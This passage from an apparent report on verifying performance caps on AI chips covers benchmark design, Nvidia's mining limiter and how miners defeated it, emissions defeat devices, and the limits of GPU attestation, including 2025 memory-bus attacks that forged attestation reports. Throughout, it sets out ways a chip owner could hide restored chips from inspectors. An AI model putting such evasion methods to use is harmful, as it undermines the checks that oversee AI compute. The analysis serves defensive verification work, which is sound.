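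k < (1 − s) / (1 + s)

With Golden and colleagues' widest spread of 14%, s is 0.07 and k must be below 0.87. A cap at a quarter of full speed is well below that limit. The fastest capped chip would measure about 27% of the typical full speed, and the slowest uncapped chip would measure 93%. An uncapped outlier that took 1.5 times as long as the median would still measure 67%, far above the fastest capped chip.

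A cap at 90% fails the condition. The fastest capped chips would measure 96% and the slowest uncapped ones 93%, so a chip that measures 95% could be capped or uncapped. If the spread were only 5%, the limit on k would rise to 0.95 and the two groups would no longer overlap, apart from outliers.

The formula assumes that a cap slows every chip in proportion, but a clock cap may not. The V100s in one of Sinha and colleagues' clusters had a maximum clock of 1,530 megahertz, but their power limit held them to between 1,300 and 1,440 during the matrix test. A clock cap at 90% of the maximum, or 1,377 megahertz, would slow only the chips that ran faster than that, so a matrix test could not show whether the slower ones had the cap. A cap at a quarter of the maximum, about 383 megahertz, would slow all of them. A lighter program would help detect the 90% cap, since most of the same chips ran at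 the full 1,530 megahertz while training the image model.

Averaging over many chips can detect a cap on the whole stock, but not the restoration of a small share of it. If individual speeds have a standard deviation of 3.5%, the average of 100 chips is accurate to about 0.35 percentage points, so the inspector could easily tell whether the owner had capped every chip at 90%. But if the owner then restored 1.6% of the chips to full speed, which was enough for a forbidden training run in the earlier example of 100,000 chips, the average would rise only from 90% to 90.16%, which is less than the measurement error.

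Comparing each chip with its own earlier result works better. If a chip's results vary by no more than 1% between runs, a 10% reduction is obvious. But the inspector would have to test every chip before the owner applied the cap, and the comparison would still be weak for chips that vary by 6% between runs. A deep cap avoids both problems, so an agreement that relies on benchmarks should use one deep cap rather than several shallow ones.

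### Why one benchmark is not enough

A cap may slow only one operation. On three generations of its GeForce consumer cards, Nvidia halved the speed of one kind of matrix arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that 8-bit arithmetic and chatbot text generation ran at about the same speed with or without the cap. An inspector who tested only those two would not have detected the cap or its removal.

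The export versions of Nvidia's data-centre chips show the same problem. No test on a single chip would have distinguished the A800 from an A100, because the difference was the A800's slower links between chips. A 64-bit benchmark alone would have made the H800 look far weaker than it was for AI, which mostly uses shorter numbers.

A minimum set would therefore need at least six tests:

| Test | What it measures | What it would miss |
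|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in every number format | Sustained arithmetic rate | Memory and link speed, and instructions that the matrix program doesn't use |
| STREAM-type test on very long arrays | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic and link speed, and disabled memory stacks |
| Writing and reading back every address | Memory available to software | Memory that firmware or fuses hide |
| All-to-all exchange and transfers between pairs of chips | Links within a server | Links that the owner has disconnected or switched off |
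| Transfers to the host computer and to other servers | Bus and network connections | Any speed beyond what the host or network can handle |
| Short runs of AI training and text generation | Limits that apply only to real AI programs | Which component causes a slow result |

The last test is the least precise. Ujeniya and colleagues exclude this kind of program from their suite because a change in the result could come from any part of the machine. An inspector still needs the test because some commercial chips slow down only when they detect a particular kind of program.

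Pairs of chips should be tested separately because an all-to-all exchange gives only one total for the group. Slower links may hold that total down and hide a link that is much faster than the cap allows.

### Test conditions and cost

The machine around the chip affects every result in the table. SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026), which covers a study by the benchmarking firm Silicon Data, argues that the surrounding system now matters more than the individual GPU. *GEM* lists several reasons, including operating system scheduling, competition for the bus, and the software layers that cloud companies use to share machines.

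An inspector could avoid most of these effects by moving the chips into its own server. This would be slow and awkward for large data-centre chips, which usually sit eight to a server, and the inspector would have to reproduce their cooling. It is more practical to leave the chips in place and start the owner's server from the inspector's disk, with the inspector's operating system, driver and test programs. Ujeniya and colleagues use the same compiled programs for every run, so the programs can't cause differences between results. They also record power, clock speed and temperature during each test, which helps explain why a chip is slow.

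The inspector also needs administrator rights to raise the clock and power limits to the highest values the chip accepts. Sinha and colleagues lacked these rights on the large clusters, so they could only confirm that the settings were at their maximum. Golden and colleagues had these rights and used them to hold chips at 1,200 megahertz for an experiment.

A cooling problem can make an uncapped chip test slow. In Sinha and colleagues' matrix test, two chips in an oil-cooled cluster took more than a second longer than the median to finish. When the team reported this, the administrators marked the pump in the chips' cabinet for investigation. An inspector should check the cooling and repeat the test before counting a slow chip as capped.

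Ujeniya and colleagues run each benchmark for at least 10 minutes, long enough to put the component under steady stress. Shorter tests are possible, and *ShuntServe* measured arithmetic, memory and network speed on all its GPU types in a total of 1,022 seconds. A chip may run faster at first than it can for an hour, because it has not yet reached its power or temperature limit. The inspector should record both the highest speed over a short interval and the long-run average, and the agreement should state which one the cap applies to.

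Running four arithmetic tests in different number formats, one memory test and one link test for 10 minutes each takes an hour per chip. The cloud company emma (2026) puts the typical rental price of an H100 at $2.20 to $3.50 an hour. At that price, testing a sample of 300 chips would cost about $660 to $1,050 in machine time, and testing all 100,000 chips in a stock would cost $220,000 to $350,000. The inspectors' time and travel would probably cost more. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* warns that profiling thousands of GPUs can take a lot of time and labour, but automation reduces the work. Ujeniya and colleagues test entire clusters every two weeks.

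## Chips that slow down for some workloads and could do so under test

A benchmark result means little if the chip runs differently during the test than at other times. In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards designed to detect one kind of program and run it at about half speed. Carmakers and phone makers have sold products that detected an official test or a benchmark and changed their behavior during it. The owner of a secretly restored AI chip could hide its speed more easily, because slowing a chip down takes only ordinary settings.

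### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find any. Mining this cryptocurrency means running one calculation, called a hash, over and over for payment, and miners measure their speed in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). In February 2021, Nvidia's blog post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 card would detect attributes of the Ethereum calculation and cut mining speed by around 50%. Nvidia later labeled cards with this limiter Lite Hash Rate (LHR).

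The limiter acted only on Ethereum's algorithm and close relatives of it, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. A picture circulated of an RTX 3060 running at 45 MH/s instead of the limited 20 to 25, but TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* noted that the card was apparently running Octopus, another currency's algorithm, which the limiter didn't target.

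On the day of the announcement, Smith and Cutress (2021) doubted that the limiter would last (*NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). They argued that miners would have to defeat only one driver and could then use it on every RTX 3060. An Nvidia spokesman replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter (TweakTown, *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*).

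Nvidia then accidentally removed most of the RTX 3060's limit on mining within three weeks of the card's launch. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes a beta driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter's code and let the card mine at full speed in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already in circulation and had no expiry date. A cap set in signed firmware on AI chips would face the same risk.

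In May 2021, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia was extending the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Nvidia couldn't slow the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using older drivers. Miners recovered the lost speed on the new cards in stages. 2Miners, which runs a mining service, tested successive versions of the program NBMiner on the RTX 3080 Ti and put the card's full speed at 116 MH/s.

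| Stage | RTX 3080 Ti speed (MH/s) | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter intact | 64 | 55% |
| August 2021 | 77–78 | 67% |
| November 2021 | 83–85 | 72% |
| May 2022 | 115–118 | 100% |

According to Sanders in *NBMiner Update Finds 'Workaround' To Nvidia LHR Mining Limiter*, the August version worked around the limiter without removing it. Because the limiter slowed only the Ethereum calculation, another program was able to use the roughly 30% of the card left idle by mining a second currency at the same time.

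The mining company NiceHash released a full unlock for Nvidia's mining limiter in May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, which went from 77 to about 109 MH/s. The 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, which had a newer limiter, stayed at about 65 MH/s. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions a few RTX 3060 owners who also saw no gain. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that a later release brought cards with the newer limiter to about 90% of full speed.

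Miners partly bypassed the RTX 3080 Ti's limiter in less than three months and defeated it in less than a year. They did this for a few dollars a day per card. Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in March 2021. A government that wanted to remove the limits on its AI accelerators would have far more to gain and far more money to spend.

The case is weaker evidence against a cap that applies to every program, because Nvidia's limiter had to identify what a program was doing and miners could exploit its mistakes. A firmware limit on clock speed doesn't depend on identifying the program, although owners have also lifted general limits on some mining cards.

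More worrying for an inspector is that the selective slowdown worked at all. It had to withstand years of attempts by a large community of miners to bypass it, while an owner trying to fool an inspector would need a similar slowdown to work for only a few hours against one team.

### A limiter for AI work

Nvidia has since sold cards with limits on AI work. The RTX 5090D, made for China, has the same hardware specifications as the RTX 5090, but Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* lists its AI speed as 2,375 trillion operations per second, 29% below the RTX 5090's 3,352. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* reports that the driver imposes the limit. Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* reports that firmware imposes the limit on the successor, the RTX 5090 D v2.

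A user on a Chinese hardware forum claimed that the RTX 5090D locks itself after three seconds of certain AI or mining work but runs generative AI normally. The claim rests on that one post. If it is right, a two-second benchmark would measure the full speed and a ten-minute one the reduced speed. A text-generation test might miss the limit.

### Cars and phones that detected a test

In emissions law, a defeat device is a part or program that makes a car run cleaner during an official test than on the road. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) lists three elements: the device detects the test, changes the car's behaviour, and so creates a gap between the test result and normal use.

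According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the full emission controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

A small university team (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*) put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, but both stayed below the limit when tested on rollers in the state regulator's laboratory. The third car met the limit except on hilly routes.

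Before the drives, the team checked the cars' engine computers and found no fault codes. They warned against generalising from three cars and didn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The project award was about $69,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

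According to *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), it was trivial to program Volkswagen's software to recognise the emissions test because the test always followed the same precisely defined procedure.

Phone makers did something similar to win benchmark comparisons. In 2013 the hardware site AnandTech reported that Samsung's Galaxy S4 let its graphics processor run at about 530 megahertz in certain benchmark apps but only 480 in other programs. Later that year Ars Technica renamed a benchmark so that Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 would not recognise it. The benchmark had scored up to 20% higher under its original name.

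These cases differ from the inspector's problem in ways that mostly favour the chip's owner. Volkswagen's software had to recognise the test because its staff weren't in the laboratory to change the car's settings. A chip's owner is on site and knows when the inspector arrives, so the chip doesn't have to detect the test. Volkswagen also needed a working emission system to pass, whereas any fast chip can run slowly. The phones reached the speeds they showed, so even an inflated score was a valid lower bound on what the hardware could do. A slowed chip's score is also a lower bound, but it is too low to be useful.

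Volkswagen was exposed because Thompson and colleagues could measure its cars in ordinary use, on public roads, without the company's help. The inspector also lacks this advantage, because an accelerator does its ordinary work inside its owner's data centre.

### Slowing a chip takes no special skill

Operators of data-centre chips often lower clock speeds and power limits to save energy, using Nvidia's standard management tool. Hobbyists do the same with consumer cards. In its mining tests, 2Miners set power limits of 70% or 80% and in one configuration fixed the voltage to hold the clock at about 1,300 to 1,350 megahertz.

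An owner who has secretly restored a chip can slow every program on it with a documented command, without modifying the firmware or finding a security flaw. An inspector with administrator rights can easily defeat this simple slowdown by switching the chip to its highest clock and power settings and running the benchmark again. A restored chip will then speed up, while one that is still capped will stay within its cap. To pass this check, the owner needs a slowdown that the inspector's commands can't reverse, either in modified firmware or in the equipment around the chip.

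### Random and real programs

The obvious defence against software that recognises a particular test is to vary the test. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes this for cars. The researchers drove variants of the official European test cycle that stayed within 15 km/h of the original speeds. One variant changed the nitrogen oxide result by 24 milligrams per kilometre. Another, with many small accelerations, produced about 3.24 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard cycle, an increase of 404 milligrams per kilometre.

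Varying the test can also produce false alarms. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) cautions against driving cycles on which physics alone would explain much higher emissions. Similarly, a chip can run an unusual program slowly for innocent reasons, such as higher power draw, so the inspector also has to run each variant on an uncapped reference chip.

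For GPUs, the inspector could vary matrix sizes and number formats at random and mix in real training jobs that the owner has never seen. Comparing how fast GPUs run different programs has already exposed selective limits, including Nvidia's mining limiter. But Nvidia wasn't trying to hide that limiter from testers, and there seems to be no published trial of this method against an owner who was trying to hide one. A prepared owner would slow every program during the inspection, and then no choice of programs would expose the limit.

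### The inspector's own host and firmware

Starting the server from the inspector's disk, as suggested in the previous section, removes the owner's driver, scripts and settings. This would probably have removed the RTX 5090D's limit, if that limit is in the driver. It does not remove limits on the accelerator itself or in the power supply and cooling. For example, an owner who restricts the cooling can make an uncapped chip lower its own clock, and the inspector's software will correctly show that the chip is hot.

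A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (Workstation Edition, 96 GB)*, describes a slowdown that persisted after changes to the host computer. The user says that a workstation card fell to about 600 megahertz under load, against a maximum of 3,090, and ran at between a tenth and a twentieth of its expected speed. He says he ruled out the driver, the operating system kernel and the motherboard's firmware as causes. The account is unverified and the cause is probably a fault, but an inspector would have trouble telling whether such a card was broken, capped, or restored to full speed and slowing down only under test.

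Loading known, approved firmware before the test leaves the owner fewer ways to slow the chip, but the test then measures the chip's speed only with that firmware. If the owner had been using a faster version, the new installation would erase the evidence. The inspector therefore needs to copy the existing firmware and benchmark the chip with it before installing the approved version. If the old firmware ran slowly during that benchmark, only examining the copy could reveal that it can run faster.

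Computing centres regularly test GPUs on hosts they control, but they control the GPUs too. There doesn't seem to be a published case of an outside inspector using a clean host to test someone else's accelerators for hidden speed.

### Measuring power and heat from outside

A meter on the power cable measures power draw without relying on what the chip reports. The software for the forum user's card reported about 600 watts while the chip stayed at about 35°C, which the user considered implausible for that much power. A meter would have shown whether the card was drawing 600 watts.

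During a benchmark, though, a restored chip draws as little power as a capped one if its owner keeps the clock low for the whole test. The meter mainly helps detect a chip that does more work than its result indicates, for example by finishing the test early and waiting before it returns the answer. That chip's power would rise and then drop, while a capped chip's would stay level.

Metering is more useful between inspections, because energy use limits how much computing a chip can have done. If a chip performs at most e operations per joule at its most efficient setting, and it used E joules, it can't have done more than

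N = e × E

operations, whatever its firmware reports. An H100 at full speed performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or about 1.4 trillion per joule. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations would take about 197 megawatt-hours for the chips alone. The real minimum is lower, because the last few hundred watts add little speed. If the most efficient setting used a third less energy per operation, the run would take about 131 megawatt-hours.

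Extra power use from restored chips is easier to detect with a meter on each server than with one meter for the whole site. Suppose a site has 100,000 capped H100s that draw 250 watts each, or 25 megawatts in total. If the owner restores 1,600 of them and runs them at 700 watts, the site's consumption rises by 0.72 megawatts, or 2.9%. That could pass for a normal fluctuation, and the owner could offset it by switching off 2,880 of the capped chips. A meter on an eight-chip server with all its chips restored would show about 5.6 kilowatts instead of 2, which is much harder to explain.

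An owner could keep the restored chips at 250 watts, where they would run well below full speed. They might still exceed the performance cap, because a restored chip can use its power more efficiently than one whose firmware has switched off most of its circuits. The owner could also power the chips from a hidden generator or an unmetered line, so the inspector would have to check the wiring. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to detect a deliberately slowed GPU with an external power meter.

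### Tests without notice

After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). An agreement on AI chips could go further and let inspectors test without notice, so the owner has no time to prepare.

An owner who controls the chips over the network could keep restored ones slow by default and speed them up only for a secret job, so an inspector would find them slow on almost every visit. If ordinary settings are slowing the chips, raising those settings from a clean host will expose them, and making the visit a surprise adds little. If modified firmware is slowing them, surprise helps only when the visit coincides with the secret job.

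Even then, the owner could cut the building's power, blame a fault, and let the chips restart in their slow state. An agreement would need a rule for outages during an inspection, such as treating an outage as a refusal unless the site's own records show a genuine failure. Operators routinely test their own GPUs, but those tests are weak evidence of how surprise inspections would go, because an operator has no reason to slow its chips during its own tests.

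## What a signed firmware report proves and how it has been forged

If the owner of a restored chip can slow it down for a speed test, the inspector needs a reading of the chip's settings that the owner can't alter. Attestation is a candidate because a key inside the chip signs the report. According to Nvidia, attestation on its data-centre GPUs shows that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. This doesn't show that the chip's speed is capped, because firmware that lets an H100 run at full speed is just as authentic as firmware that would limit it to a quarter of that speed.

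Nvidia built the feature for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a GPU in someone else's data centre and wants to keep data secret from the operator. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated area whose memory the server's Intel or AMD processor encrypts. Before sending data to the GPU, the customer asks it for a signed report. An inspector would also want to learn about a machine in a building that someone else controls. But the customer's software gives the GPU its commands, while under an agreement on capped chips the owner would do so for months at a time.

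### How an H100 produces a report

Nvidia publishes only outlines of the mechanism. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from outside. They intercepted the traffic between Nvidia's driver and an H100, and compared what they saw with the company's patents and white paper. Together with Nvidia's own documentation, their work gives this sequence:

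1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret device key into the chip's fuses. The key is unique to the chip and nobody can change it afterwards. Only one component, a security processor called SEC2, can read it. A chain of certificates links the chip's keys to Nvidia's own root certificate.
2. When the GPU starts, several small processors on it start one after another, and each checks Nvidia's signature on the next one's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip from the company Microchip makes the first check. Some of the firmware sits in flash memory on the board, and the driver on the host computer sends the rest.
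3. The GPU derives an attestation key from the identities embedded in its silicon. The certificate for this key carries a fingerprint of the firmware.
4. The inspector generates a random number, and the driver passes it to the GPU.
5. The GPU returns a report that contains the random number and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
6. The inspector's software checks the certificates, asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and checks the signature, the random number and the firmware fingerprint. It then downloads two reference files, one for the firmware stored on the board and one for the driver's version, and compares the records with them.

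Gu and colleagues couldn't see how SEC2 gets its firmware, and assume that another processor checks the firmware's signature. They also couldn't settle which processor produces the report, because an Nvidia conference talk and the patents name different ones. They think this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the part of the chip that everyone has to trust anyway. An inspector from a rival government would probably still want to know which processor it is, because they would have to find the code that signs the report before they could review it.

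The second step matters most for a cap. The driver supplies part of the firmware each time the GPU starts, so the owner chooses which signed version to send. If the cap were in that part, installing a different driver might remove it without any tampering. The next report would show the change only if the GPU were still running the faster version when the inspector requested the report.

### What the report covers

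Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's verification software returns. Most record whether a step succeeded, such as whether the signature was valid and the random number matched. The others give the versions of the driver and the stored firmware, the hardware model, a unique device number, whether the GPU checked its firmware at startup, and whether its debugging facilities are on. An optional field identifies the connections between the GPU and the switch chips that link it to other GPUs.

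None of the listed fields gives the clock speed, power limit, number of active compute units, memory size or bandwidth. The field for switch connections could help an inspector map which GPUs can work together, but it doesn't give link speeds.

The 64 records underneath contain more, but they are hard to interpret. Each is a value that has to match a reference file, and the files use generic names such as "Measurement_1". Nvidia doesn't seem to have published a guide to what each record stands for. The clearest public explanation is a reply in a thread on its developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its stored firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads.

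Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the driver directly, as the reply in the thread confirmed. The user who started the thread had compiled and loaded a modified driver and was surprised that verification still passed. The cap reported for the RTX 5090D may be in the driver. If so, a report would show neither the cap nor its removal.

A GPU's fuse settings appear to affect its attestation measurements. On some GPUs of the H100's generation, Nvidia's diagnostic software can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, so the customer needn't return the GPU. GPUs repaired this way failed attestation with a range of driver versions because their measurements no longer matched the reference values. Nvidia told customers that this wasn't a security problem and that they should upgrade the driver.

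This also matters for downgrades, because it shows that Nvidia can write fuses on at least some GPUs that have already left the factory, and that the result appears in the signed report. A treaty could perhaps use the same mechanism to permanently disable healthy memory channels. But Nvidia doesn't say how many channels can be disabled this way or how much bandwidth a repaired GPU loses, and there is no public evidence that the method works for arithmetic units.

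With the newer driver, repaired and unrepaired GPUs both pass, so a pass no longer distinguishes them. To confirm a performance cap, an inspector would need reference files that accept only the capped state. While the files were out of date, an owner with an altered chip could have blamed a failed check on a routine repair.

Clock and power settings are probably not part of the comparison. Operators change them often, and a single reference value for the power limit would make every GPU with a different setting fail. If so, a restored chip that its owner has commanded to run at a low clock would produce the same report as one running at full speed.

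It's hard to get around this by reading the settings directly. Gu and colleagues scanned the 4.2 million addresses that a host computer uses to reach an H100's control registers, which hold its settings. On an H100 in ordinary mode, about 8% of the addresses returned a non-zero value. On another in confidential mode, where a firewall hid almost everything, only 1,042 did. Nvidia doesn't document what most registers do, so Gu and colleagues couldn't interpret the readable ones. They asked the company to explain those that stay exposed.

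Many chips in a surplus stock couldn't produce such a report. Attestation currently works only on systems set up for confidential computing, which also need a suitable Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues' server had eight H100s, but their setup supported only one GPU at a time in this mode. Nvidia's list of results covers two GPU generations, those of the A100 and H100, and Intel lists support for the H100 and the newer B200 in its own attestation service.

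Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's system as the first commercial one for GPUs. Researchers have explored similar designs for other kinds of AI chip, but there seems to be no comparable independent review of attestation on AMD's accelerators. AMD's well-studied system, SEV-SNP, protects virtual machines on its server processors. An inspector therefore couldn't assume that a method developed for Nvidia's H100 would work on AMD's MI300X or a Huawei Ascend.

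### What a report about a cap would need

The most important item missing from the report is the limit itself, meaning the highest value that the firmware will accept under any command. The current value isn't enough because, like a benchmark result, it doesn't rule out a higher one a moment later. The report would need a maximum for the clock, the power, the memory speed and the links, and a readable list of the compute units, memory channels and links that fuses have switched off.

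A cap in firmware also needs protection against rollback, which means loading an older signed version from before the cap. Chipmakers usually prevent rollback by storing a minimum version number in fuses. The chip refuses anything older, and because nobody can reverse a fuse, the minimum can only rise. For this to protect a cap, the capped firmware must have a higher number than every uncapped version, and the report must include the minimum as well as the version now running. Nvidia's list gives only current versions, so an inspector can see that the chip runs capped firmware today but not whether it would still accept an older, uncapped version.

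A signed report already meets two requirements. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the device key and unique number tie it to one chip, although they don't show where that chip is.

Even a fresh report describes only one moment, so the chip would have to record its own activity to cover the months between visits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, link traffic, memory accesses and power. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Of three approaches to metering computation on the chip, Ansari considers reusing these counters the weakest against an adversary.

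Even a tamper-proof counter could miss a violation if it recorded only the monthly total of operations. Suppose a cap holds an H100 to a quarter of its 16-bit rate, about 247 trillion operations per second. A compliant chip could perform up to 6.4 × 10^20 operations in 30 days. A chip restored to full speed, run for one week and left idle for the rest of the month, would perform 6.0 × 10^20, which is below that ceiling. Recording the busiest hour would reveal the violation, because a capped chip can't exceed 8.9 × 10^17 operations in an hour and a restored one would reach 3.6 × 10^18.

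| Item in the report | What it would rule out | Present on Nvidia's GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest clock, power, memory and link speed the firmware accepts | Lifting the cap by command | No field for it |
| Units, memory channels and links that fuses have disabled | Restoring parts that the agreement switched off | Fuses affect the measurements, but no readable list |
| Oldest firmware version the chip will load | Going back to firmware from before the cap | Current versions only |
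| Inspector's random number | Reusing an old report | Yes |
| Unique chip identity | One chip signing under another's name | Yes, but without a location |
| Busiest hour since the last inspection | Lifting the cap between visits | Counters exist, but Nvidia built them for debugging |

Some of these gaps look easier to close than others. The GPU's firmware assembles the report, so Nvidia could perhaps add signed limits in an update. A tamper-resistant meter would have to be built into new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

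Even if the report includes more fields, an inspector still has to understand the firmware that fills them in. If the firmware reports a maximum clock of 0.35 gigahertz but contains an undocumented command that raises it, the false report will still have a valid signature. A matching fingerprint identifies the firmware file but doesn't show what the file does. To learn that, the inspector would need the source code, engineers who can read it, and a way to build the firmware from that code and get the same fingerprint. Gu and colleagues found that most of the relevant Nvidia code is closed.

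### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the attestation and memory encryption of server processors. Each used a cheap device placed on the memory bus, the connection between the processor and its memory. They broke into protected areas on the server's main processor but did not expose the GPU's key.

Battering RAM, a device developed by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. It needed only limited physical access to the motherboard, and the researchers say it leaves no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an attack by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University with second-hand electronics costing under $1,000. The team obtained the key that signs attestation reports on an Intel server within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's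 *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Those two attacks worked only on an older type of memory, DDR4. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended their method to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that their equipment again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes an attack that takes about three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system, which the owner of a data centre already has.

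| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | An Intel attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a protected program on an AMD server, both with DDR5 |

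The Intel key in TEE.fail came from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign any statement about any computer, and a remote customer would accept it as coming from a protected Intel machine. Their AMD result was narrower. They extracted keys that a program used inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had introduced to counter earlier software attacks.

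Chuang and colleagues tried the forged reports on services in use. One was BuilderNet, which is part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system and processes millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. Some such services let anyone join with a machine anywhere, as long as its attestation report looks right. A remote inspector of AI chips would be in a similar position, because these services also rely on the report to avoid having to trust the person who has the machine.

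### What the attacks mean for a GPU's report

The same team then attacked Nvidia's attestation. They passed off a report from a GPU in a different computer as one from their own, and ran GPU work without any protection while the checks still succeeded. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that Nvidia's scheme uses the protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the GPU's. The GPU's signature was genuine, but it did not guarantee that the GPU that signed was the one doing the work.

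An owner of capped chips could therefore forward the inspector's request to a compliant GPU somewhere else. The random number doesn't prevent this, because the other GPU signs it and returns a fresh, valid report. VIPER, the timing check for network cards described earlier, was designed to catch similar forwarding by requiring an answer within microseconds. Producing an attestation report involves several programs and a signature, which leaves far more room for a forwarding delay to go unnoticed.

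A register of chips would make forwarding much harder. If the agreement lists the unique number of every H100 at a site and requires a report from each, a restored H100 has to produce one under its own number. If the restoration changed its firmware or fuses, the measurements won't match. A compliant H100 from elsewhere can sign only under its own number, which is either missing from the site's list or already used. Forwarding would still work for a restored chip that nobody registered, but that chip wouldn't be asked for a report.

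The register also limits the damage from a stolen key, because the owner needs a key from every chip it wants to restore. Without a register, a key from one machine can be used to sign reports for any number of others, as the Intel key was. If someone found a way to extract a GPU's key in 45 minutes, the time WireTap took on an Intel server, extracting 1,600 keys would take 1,200 hours. That is 50 days of continuous work at one bench, or 5 days at ten, so the register would not delay a government for long.

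None of the three attacks extracted a GPU's key. Nvidia keeps it inside the package, where a device on the server's memory bus can't read it. Gu and colleagues think that opening the package to probe the chip would be difficult, with a high risk of ruining it. Destroying the chip is of little use to an owner who wants to keep computing with it, though it might help the owner learn how to attack other chips without damaging them. Researchers did breach the security processor of one Nvidia GPU in 2026, which the next section discusses along with restored chips.

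An on-site inspector can avoid much of the problem by moving a sample of GPUs into the inspection team's own server. The inspector then controls the processor that passes requests to the GPUs, so the owner gains nothing by forging an Intel or AMD report. The attacks of 2025 therefore damage plans for checking chips over the internet much more than plans for on-site inspections.

### What the vendors replied

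Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access, and that it wouldn't issue a CVE, the standard public entry for a security flaw. It pointed to a setting on newer Xeon processors that checks memory integrity and gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After the DDR5 attack, Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation.

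A software fix may not be possible. Chuang and colleagues trace the problem partly to how server processors encrypt memory, because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Processor makers accepted this so they could protect up to a terabyte of memory, instead of the 512 megabytes that the earlier design allowed. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption engine with an update, and the researchers expect such attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Intel and AMD released software fixes in 2024 for the KU Leuven team's previous attack, BadRAM, but the team says the underlying hardware was still exposed a year later.

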